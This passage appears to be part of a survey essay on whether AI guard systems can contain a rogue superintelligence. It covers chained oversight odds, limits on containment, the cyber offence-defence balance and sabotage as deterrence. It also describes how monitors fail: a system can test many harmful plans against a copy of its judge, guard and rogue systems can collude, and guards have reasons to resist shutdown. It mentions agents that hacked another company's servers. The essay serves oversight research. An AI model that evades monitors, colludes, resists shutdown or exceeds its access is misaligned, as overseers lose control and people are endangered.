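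Later work has mostly developed new methods of oversight instead of repeating the games with stronger models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to supervise agents in use, with mathematical guarantees, and describes it as complementary to the work of Engels and colleagues. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that their measurements lack a theory of how people should allocate oversight, and offers one. There is also little practical experience to compare the estimates with. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers use other techniques to control agents as they run, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that these make a powerful, possibly misaligned system safe to deploy.

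### Chains of guards

A large gap may be easier to cross in stages. A trusted system can check one slightly stronger than itself, and that stronger system can then check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It is more precise than the general hope that last year's models can guard this year's, because one can calculate how many stages to use.

Let D be the total gap in general ability between the first guard and the final adversary, n the number of steps, and A the guard's advantage over an equally able opponent. If a point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role, the chance that every step succeeds is

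[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

If the total gap is 800 points and the guard's advantage is 400, a single guard is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each guard is 400 points behind in general ability, but its advantage cancels this, so each contest is even and the chance of winning both is 25%. With four steps, each guard is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. With eight steps, each guard wins 85% of the time, but the whole chain's chance of success falls to 27% because all eight guards must win.

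| Steps across an 800-point gap | No advantage for the guard | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A guard with no advantage gains nothing from extra steps, because it faces a stronger opponent at every step and each one is another chance to lose. Even if the guard would beat an equal opponent 99% of the time, as in the last column, the chain has about a 12% chance of failing at some step.

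People may not know where the chain failed, because a check that misses a rogue system looks the same as one that correctly approves a safe system. The rogue system would then become a trusted guard and could approve others like itself. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that real ones may not be. If all the guards shared a blind spot, a chain of four might be little better than a single guard.

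### Winning again and again

A counter-system would also have to keep winning as new systems appear or old ones try again. The risk accumulates like the yearly risk of losing control. If each contest carries an independent chance p of permanent failure, the chance of keeping control through k contests is (1 − p)^k. Engels and colleagues use this to calculate a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of keeping control to fall to 50%.

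When p is 1%, the half-life is about 69 contests, which is nearly six years at one contest a month or ten weeks at one a day. A guard with a 400-point advantage over an otherwise equal opponent loses 9% of its contests. If every loss were permanent, its half-life would be about seven contests, compared with one contest for a guard with no advantage.

The advantage has to be very large if there are many contests. For people to have a 90% chance of keeping control through 1,000 contests, the chance of a permanent loss in each one can be no more than about one in 9,500. If every loss were permanent, a guard as intelligent as its opponents would need an advantage of roughly 1,600 points. Engels and colleagues point out that regulators already set targets this strict for other technologies. In the United States, a nuclear reactor should have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage each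 year.

However, people can recover from many losses. When OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's servers, their overseers lost a contest but later moved to contain them. If people could recover from 99 out of every 100 losses, a guard that lost 1% of its contests would have a half-life of about 6,900 contests instead of 69. Backups, independent power switches and people who can run essential services without AI could therefore help as much as a much more intelligent guard. Recovering also gives the guard's makers a chance to learn from its failures. But a more capable rogue system would probably leave fewer opportunities to recover.

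### What no guard can check

A guard that could always recognise a dangerous program before it ran would not need to win a contest against it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that such a guard is impossible, however intelligent it is. The argument starts from Turing's proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

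Their proof works as follows:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always correctly decides whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T that only calculates and has no effect on the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever. By deciding whether it is harmful, the checker also decides whether T stops.
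4. This would work for every T, so the checker could solve the problem that Turing proved no program can solve. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

This result would also apply to a more intelligent checker, because it would still be a program. A related theorem by the mathematician Henry Rice extends the result from harm to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have it and others do not. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces Rice's proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

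But the proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. People can still prove that some particular programs are safe, and a cautious guard might approve only those. It would block some harmless programs, so it would not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow whatever it does not expect to do harm. It could still prevent harm if its proofs covered everything that mattered.

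Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to be aligned from the start, so that nobody has to test an arbitrary model afterwards, and guaranteeing that each system stops after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered restricting programs to kinds that people can check, as engineers do for train scheduling. They rejected this for superintelligence because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and have to respond to the state of the whole world. They argue reasonably that a checkable machine might be much less useful, but their theorem doesn't prove it. People could still decide that a less useful machine was worth having if they could be sure it was safe.

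They can make that choice for the counter-system, which they will build themselves, and it would be easier if the counter-system had only one narrow job. But they cannot make it for a rogue system that somebody else has already released, so the counter-system would have to judge that system by what it did, and would sometimes be wrong.

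## Whether attack or defence gains more from AI

A counter-system that judges a rogue system by its actions will sometimes react late and have to protect people from an attack already under way. How hard that is depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a given amount of skill and resources achieves more in attack or in protection. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to help explain when states go to war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites a military rule of thumb that an invading army needs to be three times the size of the defending one. In computer security, many, but not all, specialists think the attacker has the advantage.

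An attacker can have several advantages over an equally intelligent defender. A burglar needs only one open window, so the householder has to lock them all. Harm can also be much quicker than repair, as when a fire destroys in an hour a house that took a year to build. Some losses are permanent. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't undo the theft of a secret, and nobody can revive the dead. An attacker who fails can often try again.

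### Searching for the same flaws

People who attack computers and people who defend them both spend much of their time looking for program flaws that would let an intruder in, whether to use them or to repair them.

Suppose a program has 100 such flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For a single flaw the chance of this is p(1 − p), so the chance for the whole program is

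1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

If both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker is almost certain to get in. If both find 99%, its chance falls to 63%, and at 99.9% it falls to about 10%. Once both are good, further equal improvement helps the defender because the program has a limited number of flaws. Lohn makes a similar point without figures. He says the common belief that the best attackers can eventually breach any target holds only if there are many new flaws to discover. Defenders with enough AI might repair most of them, leaving even a superhuman attacker with little to use.

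The calculation assumes the two sides search independently. Lohn imagines a superior defender that has blocked a million methods of attack and an inferior attacker that knows only a thousand. The attacker still succeeds if the defender has missed any of those thousand. But if the better searcher finds everything the worse one finds, only an equally capable attacker has a chance. Two copies of the same model might well find nearly the same flaws, and then the result would depend on which searched first.

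Important systems also have several layers of protection. An attacker with a 63% chance of getting past each of three independent layers would get past all three only 25% of the time. If it could make ten separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 94%. But failed attempts may warn the defender and reveal the attacker's methods.

### Finding, repairing and installing

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. The software's maker has to write and test a correction, known as a patch, and then every user has to install it.

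The best evidence on finding and repairing software flaws comes from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws, and Anthropic gave them access so that they could search their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not obtain the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they published, an increase of about 36 per company each month, and published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They still repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

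Mosk also found that the share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The share fell because companies published more flaws, while the number exploited stayed the same. For example, if a company publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4%, but if it then publishes 2,800 and attackers again exploit 14, the share is 0.5%. This suggests that the companies found many flaws attackers had not reached, and that publishing them did not lead to more attacks.

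Companies without the model may have benefited too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved to software that Mythos Preview had not searched. Those who had worked only on the selected companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the companies and Chinese companies publish flaws under different rules. Mosk also could not see whether customers installed the patches.

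Lohn argues that writing patches has not been the main difficulty, because organisations usually take much longer to install them. An update may require a restart or break something else, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because some cannot stop running and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Even if an AI system found every flaw and wrote every patch within a day, these systems would remain exposed for a long time. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster.

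The delay matters more once a flaw is public, because attackers then know where to look. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents broke into a real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. An organisation that installs updates once a month is far too slow to stop such an attack.

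AI can also slow defenders down. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models take seconds to produce convincing but false reports of flaws, which experts then spend hours or days checking. The companies in Mosk's study coped with a large number of real flaws, but they are among the richest in the world. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may not have time to check a large number of false reports.

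Cosandal and colleagues built a mathematical model of the race. New flaws appear at rate γ. The defender discovers each flaw at rate δ and repairs the discovered ones in turn at rate μ. Meanwhile, each attacker working on an open flaw attracts others at rate λ, and finishes and leaves at rate θ, so the number of attackers grows at rate λ − θ. The average number of successful attacks on a flaw stays finite only if

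δ > λ − θ and μ − γ > λ − θ.

The defender therefore has to discover flaws faster than the attackers multiply, and needs enough repair capacity left over after keeping up with new flaws. If it falls short on either, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that the average number of attackers has no limit. A defender that can divide a fixed total between the discovery rate δ and the repair rate μ does best when δ equals μ − γ. If repairs are already behind, buying more AI to find flaws is a poor use of money.

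The model also shows how AI could make people less safe while speeding up both sides equally. In an invented example, attackers attract others at a rate λ of 5 a week and finish and leave at a rate θ of 4, so they grow at a rate of 1, and a defender who discovers flaws at a rate of 2 is ahead. If AI doubles the rates of attraction and discovery, the attackers' growth rate rises to 10 − 4 = 6 but the discovery rate rises only to 4, so the defender falls behind. If AI also doubled the rate at which attackers leave, their growth rate would be 10 − 8 = 2 and the defender would stay ahead. The outcome therefore depends on which activities AI accelerates. Real attackers can't multiply forever, and in a version of the model where they gradually lose interest, the average stays finite.

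### What AI agents can already do

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Mosk, the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, when no model had succeeded at that level a year earlier. AISI also built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over completely. The model finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The test shows that AI agents can now take over a poorly guarded network from start to finish. But the network had no active defenders, so the test gives little evidence of how agents would do against an equally capable guard.

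*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European product-security law, reports a smaller experiment that did have agents on both sides. In 23 contests, defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents gained a first foothold in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal. The stricter standard is the relevant one for a counter-system, which has failed if it patches half the flaws but an attacker gets in through another.

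Defenders may need AI agents that can attack in order to improve their defences. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect most targets, because designing an attack on a small company was not worth an expert's time. An agent can try thousands of small companies at little extra cost and make a profit even if most attempts fail. Developers train their models to refuse such work, but criminals can remove that training from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must learn how AI agents attack before criminals use such agents against them.

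Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping attacking agents inside closed copies of real systems and recording everything they do. Developers would use the records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those. The proposal makes sense, since an agent that has never seen a realistic attack would be bad at judging which flaws matter. But it depends on the attacking agents staying inside the copies, and the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 had also been in a test environment. The researchers accept that keeping these abilities out of the wrong hands would be a significant challenge. Their survey, which predates Mythos Preview, also reports that the best agent fixed only 22.3% of the flaws in one patching test.

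Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting who can use the strongest models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety framework. It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to give selected defenders access with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak programme. If similar models find similar flaws, even a few months' head start could help defenders, as long as they use it to install patches as well as to find flaws.

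A head start for some defenders leaves others behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that a country may face attackers with the best models while its own defenders can't use them because of price or another government's export rules, and that a supplier can withdraw access later. Organisations with little money and old computers may be unable to use AI defences even if they can get them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that hospitals and power companies need tools they know to be reliable, and there is no standard way to check this for AI. Attackers, by contrast, can use a tool that often fails. The report considers it uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

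### The defender's home ground

Lohn reviewed nine arguments that attack has the advantage and nine that defence does, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Several of the arguments for defence would apply to a rogue system that tried to spread through other people's computers.

The owner of a network can install as much computing power as it can afford and use it to examine everything on the network. An intruder has to use the victim's own machines, where a large program might attract attention, or send data back to a computer elsewhere, which the owner might also notice. Lohn thinks intruders may therefore have to use smaller and less capable AI. A rogue superintelligence might equal the counter-system while running in a large data centre but be much weaker on a collection of hijacked office computers. The defender loses this advantage if the rogue system rents a data centre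 under a false name or never needs to leave the one it started in.

Defenders can also deliberately slow some actions. A network can lock an account after several wrong passwords, or hold a large file transfer until a person approves it, and even a faster attacker has to wait. Defenders can openly warn everyone else about a new method of attack, while attackers who share their methods risk informing the defenders. Lohn also counts it as an advantage that defence is legal, and notes that defenders can limit the damage in advance by keeping the most dangerous equipment off the internet.

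These advantages belong to whichever side is protecting a place, which is not always the counter-system. When the counter-system hunts a rogue system, the rogue system is protecting its hiding places. The counter-system must find every copy, so the rogue system could have the advantage of needing only one success both when it attacks and when it hides. The counter-system's best option is to get help from the owners of the computers where copies may be hiding, since it would otherwise have to break into them.

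### When the harm can spread by itself

Software is fairly favourable to defenders because a patch costs almost nothing to copy. In biology, every person needs a separate dose of a vaccine, and the disease spreads while they wait.

Suppose cases double every four days and a vaccine arrives after 100 days. By then, one case will have become about 33 million. If AI halved the wait to 50 days, there would be about 5,800. If people instead slowed the spread so that cases doubled only every 20 days, there would be 32 after 100 days. Real epidemics don't grow so regularly, but the example shows why protective equipment can help more than a faster vaccine. Masks and clean air also work against diseases nobody has identified yet, so people can prepare them in advance. Earlier detection helps in the same way as a faster vaccine, because work on the vaccine can start while there are fewer cases.

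AI could help spot an outbreak and design a vaccine, but much of the delay comes after the design. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and manufacture took most of the rest of the year. Vaccinating a population, like installing a software patch, takes time that intelligence can only partly reduce. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that attackers have a significant advantage in biology, and note that many viruses still have no cure. They favour preventing attacks, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for known dangerous organisms.

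A counter-system could defeat a rogue system and still fail to protect people, because switching off the rogue system would not stop a disease that was already spreading. The two sides also face unequal danger, since machines don't catch human diseases. A counter-system would find it much easier to protect only itself than to protect people.

Some people hope to avoid such situations through defensive acceleration, developing protective technology faster than harmful technology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this can work in every field that matters. The defences would have to arrive quickly and remain good enough as weapons improved. Threats of punishment would not stop terrorists who are willing to die, so the defences would have to block each kind of attack. If there were five kinds and people had an independent 95% chance of being able to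 block each one, they would have only a 77% chance of being able to block all five.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and they argue that defensive acceleration is an inadequate alternative to a halt. Their main example is biological weapons, and they do not show that defence would fail in most other fields. But a single field in which an attack could be catastrophic and defence could not keep up would be enough for their argument. They accept that protective technology could avoid some risks, and that controls on dangerous materials would make it more likely to succeed. Those controls would require much more government involvement than many supporters of defensive acceleration have in mind.

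### Deterrence by sabotage

If attack is easier than defence, people who want to prevent a rogue superintelligence could attack the project that is building it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do so. A state that raced to build a superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would threaten everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, the state might not try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the leading powers are already in this position.

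Rivals do not need equal intelligence to stop such a project. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which cannot be moved. Rivals could start with spying and hidden sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and destroy the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. LeCun's remark that a virus can kill a person applies here, because the weaker side only has to break something the stronger side depends on.

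They think states would have to maintain this balance deliberately. Each would need to know what its rivals would regard as a bid for dominance and how they would respond. Inspections could help distinguish such a bid from an ordinary commercial service, and placing data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack. States might also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

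The more a state hopes to gain from a project, the more reliable the sabotage has to be to deter it. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. Leaving aside any further retaliation, the project is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90%. If success would be worth 1,000, the chance has to exceed 99.9%. A government that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, or that feared a rival was about to get it, might be very hard to deter.

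Barnett and Scher raise several other doubts. Rivals have to discover a forbidden project and disable it before it can produce a dangerous system. This is easier while training requires many thousands of specialised chips, but there might be little warning if a small amount of extra training could make an existing model dangerous. The victim would learn from each act of sabotage which weakness to repair, so the method might stop working after a few uses. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the model while still allowing rival governments to get in. Leaders might hesitate to attack another great power's data centres in peacetime, in which case the threat would not be credible.

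Even a stable balance would not make AI systems safe. Barnett and Scher point out that two states could stop threatening each other and still build misaligned systems for economic reasons. The threat of sabotage might postpone a rogue superintelligence, but it would not stop one that had already copied itself to other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would give states a reason to accept inspections, and so lead to safer AI development. They do not intend it to last for decades.

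Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the plan to build a counter-system. The deterrent works only while data centres remain easy to attack, but a counter-system has to survive attacks from an opponent as intelligent as itself, so its makers would need to fortify it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid such fortification. Other governments might not believe that a superintelligence was purely for defence, and they would have the same reasons to sabotage it as any other. An international network such as the one Bengio proposes might reassure its members, but a powerful state outside it could still see it as a bid for dominance.

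## Whether the counter-system can be trusted

The makers of a counter-system have reason to fear it, as rival governments do, because anything able to defeat a superintelligence could probably defeat them too. Making the counter-system safe seems to require solving the same problem it is meant to solve. If its makers know how to do that, they could use the same knowledge on the superintelligence they are worried about, and would have much less need of a counter-system. If they don't, the counter-system may become the next rogue system.

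The dilemma is less severe if the rogue system's maker was careless or malicious, because safe methods might exist that the maker didn't use. It applies fully if even careful developers can't tell whether their systems are misaligned.

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell found Zador's protector robots terrifying but did not explain why. Bengio inferred that the protectors would have weapons and could be misaligned like any other machine, so people might be safer without them. Russell neither confirmed nor corrected this. Bengio also wondered whether the two sides were willing to accept different risks. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell might not be if the remaining 0.1% could mean the end of humanity.

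### When a second system reduces the risk

Suppose two equally powerful systems each have an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system takes control unless an aligned one stops it. With a single system, the risk is 10%. With two, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned and an 18% chance that exactly one is. If the aligned system stops the misaligned one nine times out of ten, the total risk is 1% + 1.8%, or 2.8%. If it succeeds only half the time, the risk is 1% + 9%, or 10%, the same as with a single system.

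This is true for any starting risk. If p is each system's chance of being misaligned and w is the chance that a sound system beats a misaligned one, the total risk is

p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − w).

When w is one half, this simplifies to p. A second superintelligence therefore gives people no protection if it is as likely to go wrong as the first and has no better than an even chance of winning a contest between them. If the two systems have different chances of being misaligned and the contest is even, the total risk is the average of those chances, so adding a counter-system that is more likely to be misaligned than the first system increases the risk.

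The result changes if a misaligned guard can do less damage, for example because it can only refuse permission for another system's actions and cannot take control itself. If only the guard is misaligned, it may hold up useful work, but it does not cause a catastrophe. Even with w at one half, the risk falls to 5.5%, made up of 1% from cases where both are misaligned and 4.5% from cases where a sound guard loses. The best replies to the objection therefore try to make the guard less dangerous than the system it guards against.

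### A narrower task

A general-purpose superintelligence would need to respect nearly everything people care about, while a guard only has to recognise and stop rogue systems. The guard's makers can also limit its abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to make an AI system safer, including restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take and shortening how far ahead it plans. A system that could not plan more than an hour ahead would find it hard to carry out a takeover that needed months of preparation.

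But a guard against a superintelligence has to understand the most dangerous subjects, including how a clever opponent might deceive people, break into computers and hide copies of itself. Much of that knowledge is what the guard would need to do these things itself. A short planning horizon would also be a handicap against an opponent that plans years ahead.

A guard whose goal is to stop as many rogue systems as possible would also have reason to resist being switched off, because it can't stop any of them while it is off. Russell's coffee robot has a similar reason to disable its off switch. The robot has more reason to do so when it has more cups to deliver, and a guard's job never ends, because a new rogue system could always appear. The guard would probably also stop more rogue systems if it had more compute. Its goal would therefore lead it to avoid shutdown and acquire compute, the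 same instrumental goals that make a rogue system dangerous.

Even a narrow goal is hard to word. Zador wanted protector robots to have only one goal, which was to prevent other robots from killing people. Taken literally, this goal gives no weight to deaths that the protector itself causes. A protector could also achieve it by destroying every other robot, including those that hospitals depend on. Designers could correct both mistakes if they noticed them.

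LeCun proposed instead that the guard learn what people consider acceptable, like the discriminator in a GAN. Bengio objected that such learned judges are biased, and gave two examples. In actor-critic learning, one part of a program, the "actor", chooses actions and another, the "critic", estimates how good they are. Designers use the critic's estimates to steady the actor's learning, but they do not make a high score from the critic the actor's objective, because the estimates are biased. In a GAN, if the discriminator stops learning, the generator may end up producing a single kind of output that fools it.

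A working system that searches for approval can turn a judge's small error rate into a large chance that a harmful plan is approved. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If the system proposes a single harmful plan, it will almost certainly be rejected. If the system can privately test 5,000 different harmful plans against a copy of the judge, and the errors are independent, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that the judge will approve. LeCun's discriminator would keep learning, which would help, but it could learn only from mistakes that somebody noticed.

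### A guard without goals

Bengio and colleagues have tried to avoid the problem by designing a guard that does not pursue goals. They call it Scientist AI and intend it to explain and predict the world without acting on it. One part, a world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is, given how well the data support each theory.

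To use Scientist AI as a guardrail, people would connect it to an agent that does have goals. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a limit people have set.

An invented example shows why the guardrail considers several theories at once. An agent asks to install new software at a waterworks. The best-supported theory, with a 95% chance of being right, gives the installation a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory, with a 5% chance of being right, puts the chance of harm at 40%. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the installation. A guardrail that used only the best-supported theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

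The same method could help with the meaning of "harm". Bengio and colleagues think it is impossible to define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. But Scientist AI could estimate the probability of each interpretation of an instruction, as well as of each event. If an action is harmful under an interpretation with a 10% chance of being correct, a cautious guard could block the action without deciding which interpretation is right.

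Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons to expect this system to be safer than an agent. Its training objective would not depend on what happens after it makes a prediction, so influencing events would not help it meet that objective. The objective would also have a single best solution, giving the correct probabilities, and more compute should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

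A system without goals could still affect the world through its predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would ask Scientist AI to make predictions about an imagined world where Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. This suits a guard well, because people want to know what the agent's action would do if nothing stopped it.

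Scientist AI is still mainly a research plan. The 2025 paper argues for it without equations and does not describe a finished guard that people could compare with existing monitors.

It might not be enough. A real system has limited compute, so it can only approximate the best solution, and the approximation might contain a hidden agent. The paper discusses how agency could emerge and how to prevent it. The system could also fail more simply, by being confidently wrong about unfamiliar situations, which are the ones a superintelligence is most likely to create.

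Some questions also have no reliable answer. The system estimates the probability of harm given certain premises by dividing the probability that both the harm and the premises occur by the probability of the premises. The result is undefined if the premises have a probability of zero. If their probability is close to zero, a tiny error in estimating it can change the result greatly. A guard may therefore have trouble with a plan that depends on something to which it assigns almost no probability.

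Even if a guardrail limits the risk of each action, the total risk can grow large. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent takes 10,000 actions an hour. If every action is just below the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches about 50% within three days. Most actions would be far safer than this, but people would still need to limit the agent's combined risk over months or years.

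Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent. A company that wanted to dominate a market could ask it which of a thousand possible actions was most likely to achieve this, take that action, and ask again. Together, the company and the predictor would act as a system with a goal, even though the predictor had none of its own. Keeping the predictor harmless therefore depends partly on controlling how people use it.

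The guardrail's most important limitation as a counter-system is that it can check only actions submitted to it. A developer can make its own agent submit every action for approval, but a rogue system that has escaped from someone else's computers will not do so. Hunting the rogue system would require a long series of actions chosen to achieve a goal, which is what an agent does. Scientist AI could advise people hunting it, but they would have to act at human speed or hand the work to an agent that Scientist AI checked.

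### Shared flaws

People may not need a perfect guard, because a catastrophe requires both the working system and the guard to fail. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if the guard fails in half of the cases in which the working system fails, both fail 5% of the time. The guard's overall failure rate can still be 10%, so testing it by itself would not reveal the difference.

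More guards may not help much either. If a third guard also failed 10% of the time and the failures were independent, the chance that all three fail would be 0.1%. But suppose the failures are linked by a single flaw that all the systems share. This flaw would have to appear about 4.7% of the time to produce the 5% figure for two systems. A third guard would then reduce the chance of a joint failure only from 5% to 4.7%, and a hundred more would hardly reduce it further.

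Shared training data can create this kind of dependence. Developers train most large language models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies may learn the same errors or lack the same information. Developers also train some models on the output of others. Nvidia's researchers, for example, used another model's worked solutions to train the Nemotron models for programming contests. A model trained this way may acquire the other model's blind spots.

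Training methods matter as much as data. Bengio and colleagues trace the danger of misaligned agents to two widely used methods. A system trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human deception or the human desire to survive, and one trained to maximise a reward may pursue it in ways its makers did not intend. If the guard's makers use the same methods, the guard may have the same faults. And if the same people judge both systems' answers during training, both may learn to exploit what those people miss.

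Making the guard independent conflicts with the requirement that it be equally intelligent. The easiest way to get a guard exactly as capable as a system is to run a second copy of that system, but a copy is also the guard most likely to share its flaws. A guard built by different people, with different data and methods, would fail more independently but might be much less capable. If only one company can build a system of a certain ability, nobody can have a guard that is both equal to it and truly independent of it.

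Developers can improve matters by choosing guards that fail in different ways, even if some are weaker. A simple program that checks whether an agent has exceeded its spending limit is far less intelligent than the agent, but the agent's mistaken beliefs about economics won't affect it. For some tasks, a clever but untrusted system can also produce a proof that a simple program checks line by line. Flaws in the system may prevent it from finding a proof, but the checker will reject an invalid one unless the checker itself has a bug. As with the safety proofs discussed earlier, this works only for claims that people can state precisely enough to prove.

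### Bargains between machines

Collusion is cooperation between AI systems against the people who set them to check each other. It is worse than an accidental joint failure because the systems would be coordinating their failures on purpose. They could collude without goodwill or a shared final goal, as long as each expected to gain more from a deal than from doing what people asked.

Suppose a rogue system and its guard are both misaligned and have different goals, and each values full control of the world's resources at 100. If they fought, each would have an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each would expect to gain half of 80, or 40. If they split the resources evenly without fighting, each would get 50. Both would therefore prefer a deal to a fight, as two companies may settle a lawsuit to avoid legal costs.

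The guard could also do its job and report the rogue system. Suppose people would then keep the guard running and give it extra compute, a reward it values at 10. If people discovered the deal, both systems would get nothing. The guard does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. People could lower this threshold by offering more. A reward the guard valued at 30 would lower it to 40%.

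Distrust between the systems also helps people. If the guard thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner will break the agreement and leave it with nothing, the deal is worth half as much. With the original reward of 10, a 60% chance of discovery would then be enough to make the guard report.

Yudkowsky expects very intelligent machines to overcome this distrust. Two people who make a secret agreement can't read each other's minds, but two programs might be able to inspect each other's code or predict each other's choices. Trust would be especially easy between copies of the same program, because each could expect the other to reason as it did. Designers could rule out a deal by giving the systems exactly opposite goals, so that any gain for one would be a loss for the other. But nobody knows how to set a powerful system's goals that precisely, and a machine with the exact opposite of a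 bad goal might be just as dangerous to people.

Drexler, who had earlier defended the confinement of superhuman devices, argues that people can prevent collusion without first making each system trustworthy. He traces the idea to a conversation in about 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out the argument in full, and he returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). His answer is to design the conditions under which the systems work. These are the conditions he considers relevant:

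| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | It fails unless all take part |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only through a few limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's choices | Each makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do |
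| They all know that these conditions hold | They do not share knowledge of their situation |

Drexler thinks developers would often choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. A company that wants a good plan may ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism. The critics need not see one another's work or remember earlier questions. People then use the criticisms to choose a plan, and specialised systems carry it out in small steps while others monitor the results. Drexler compares this with human organisations, which already accomplish things that no individual could.

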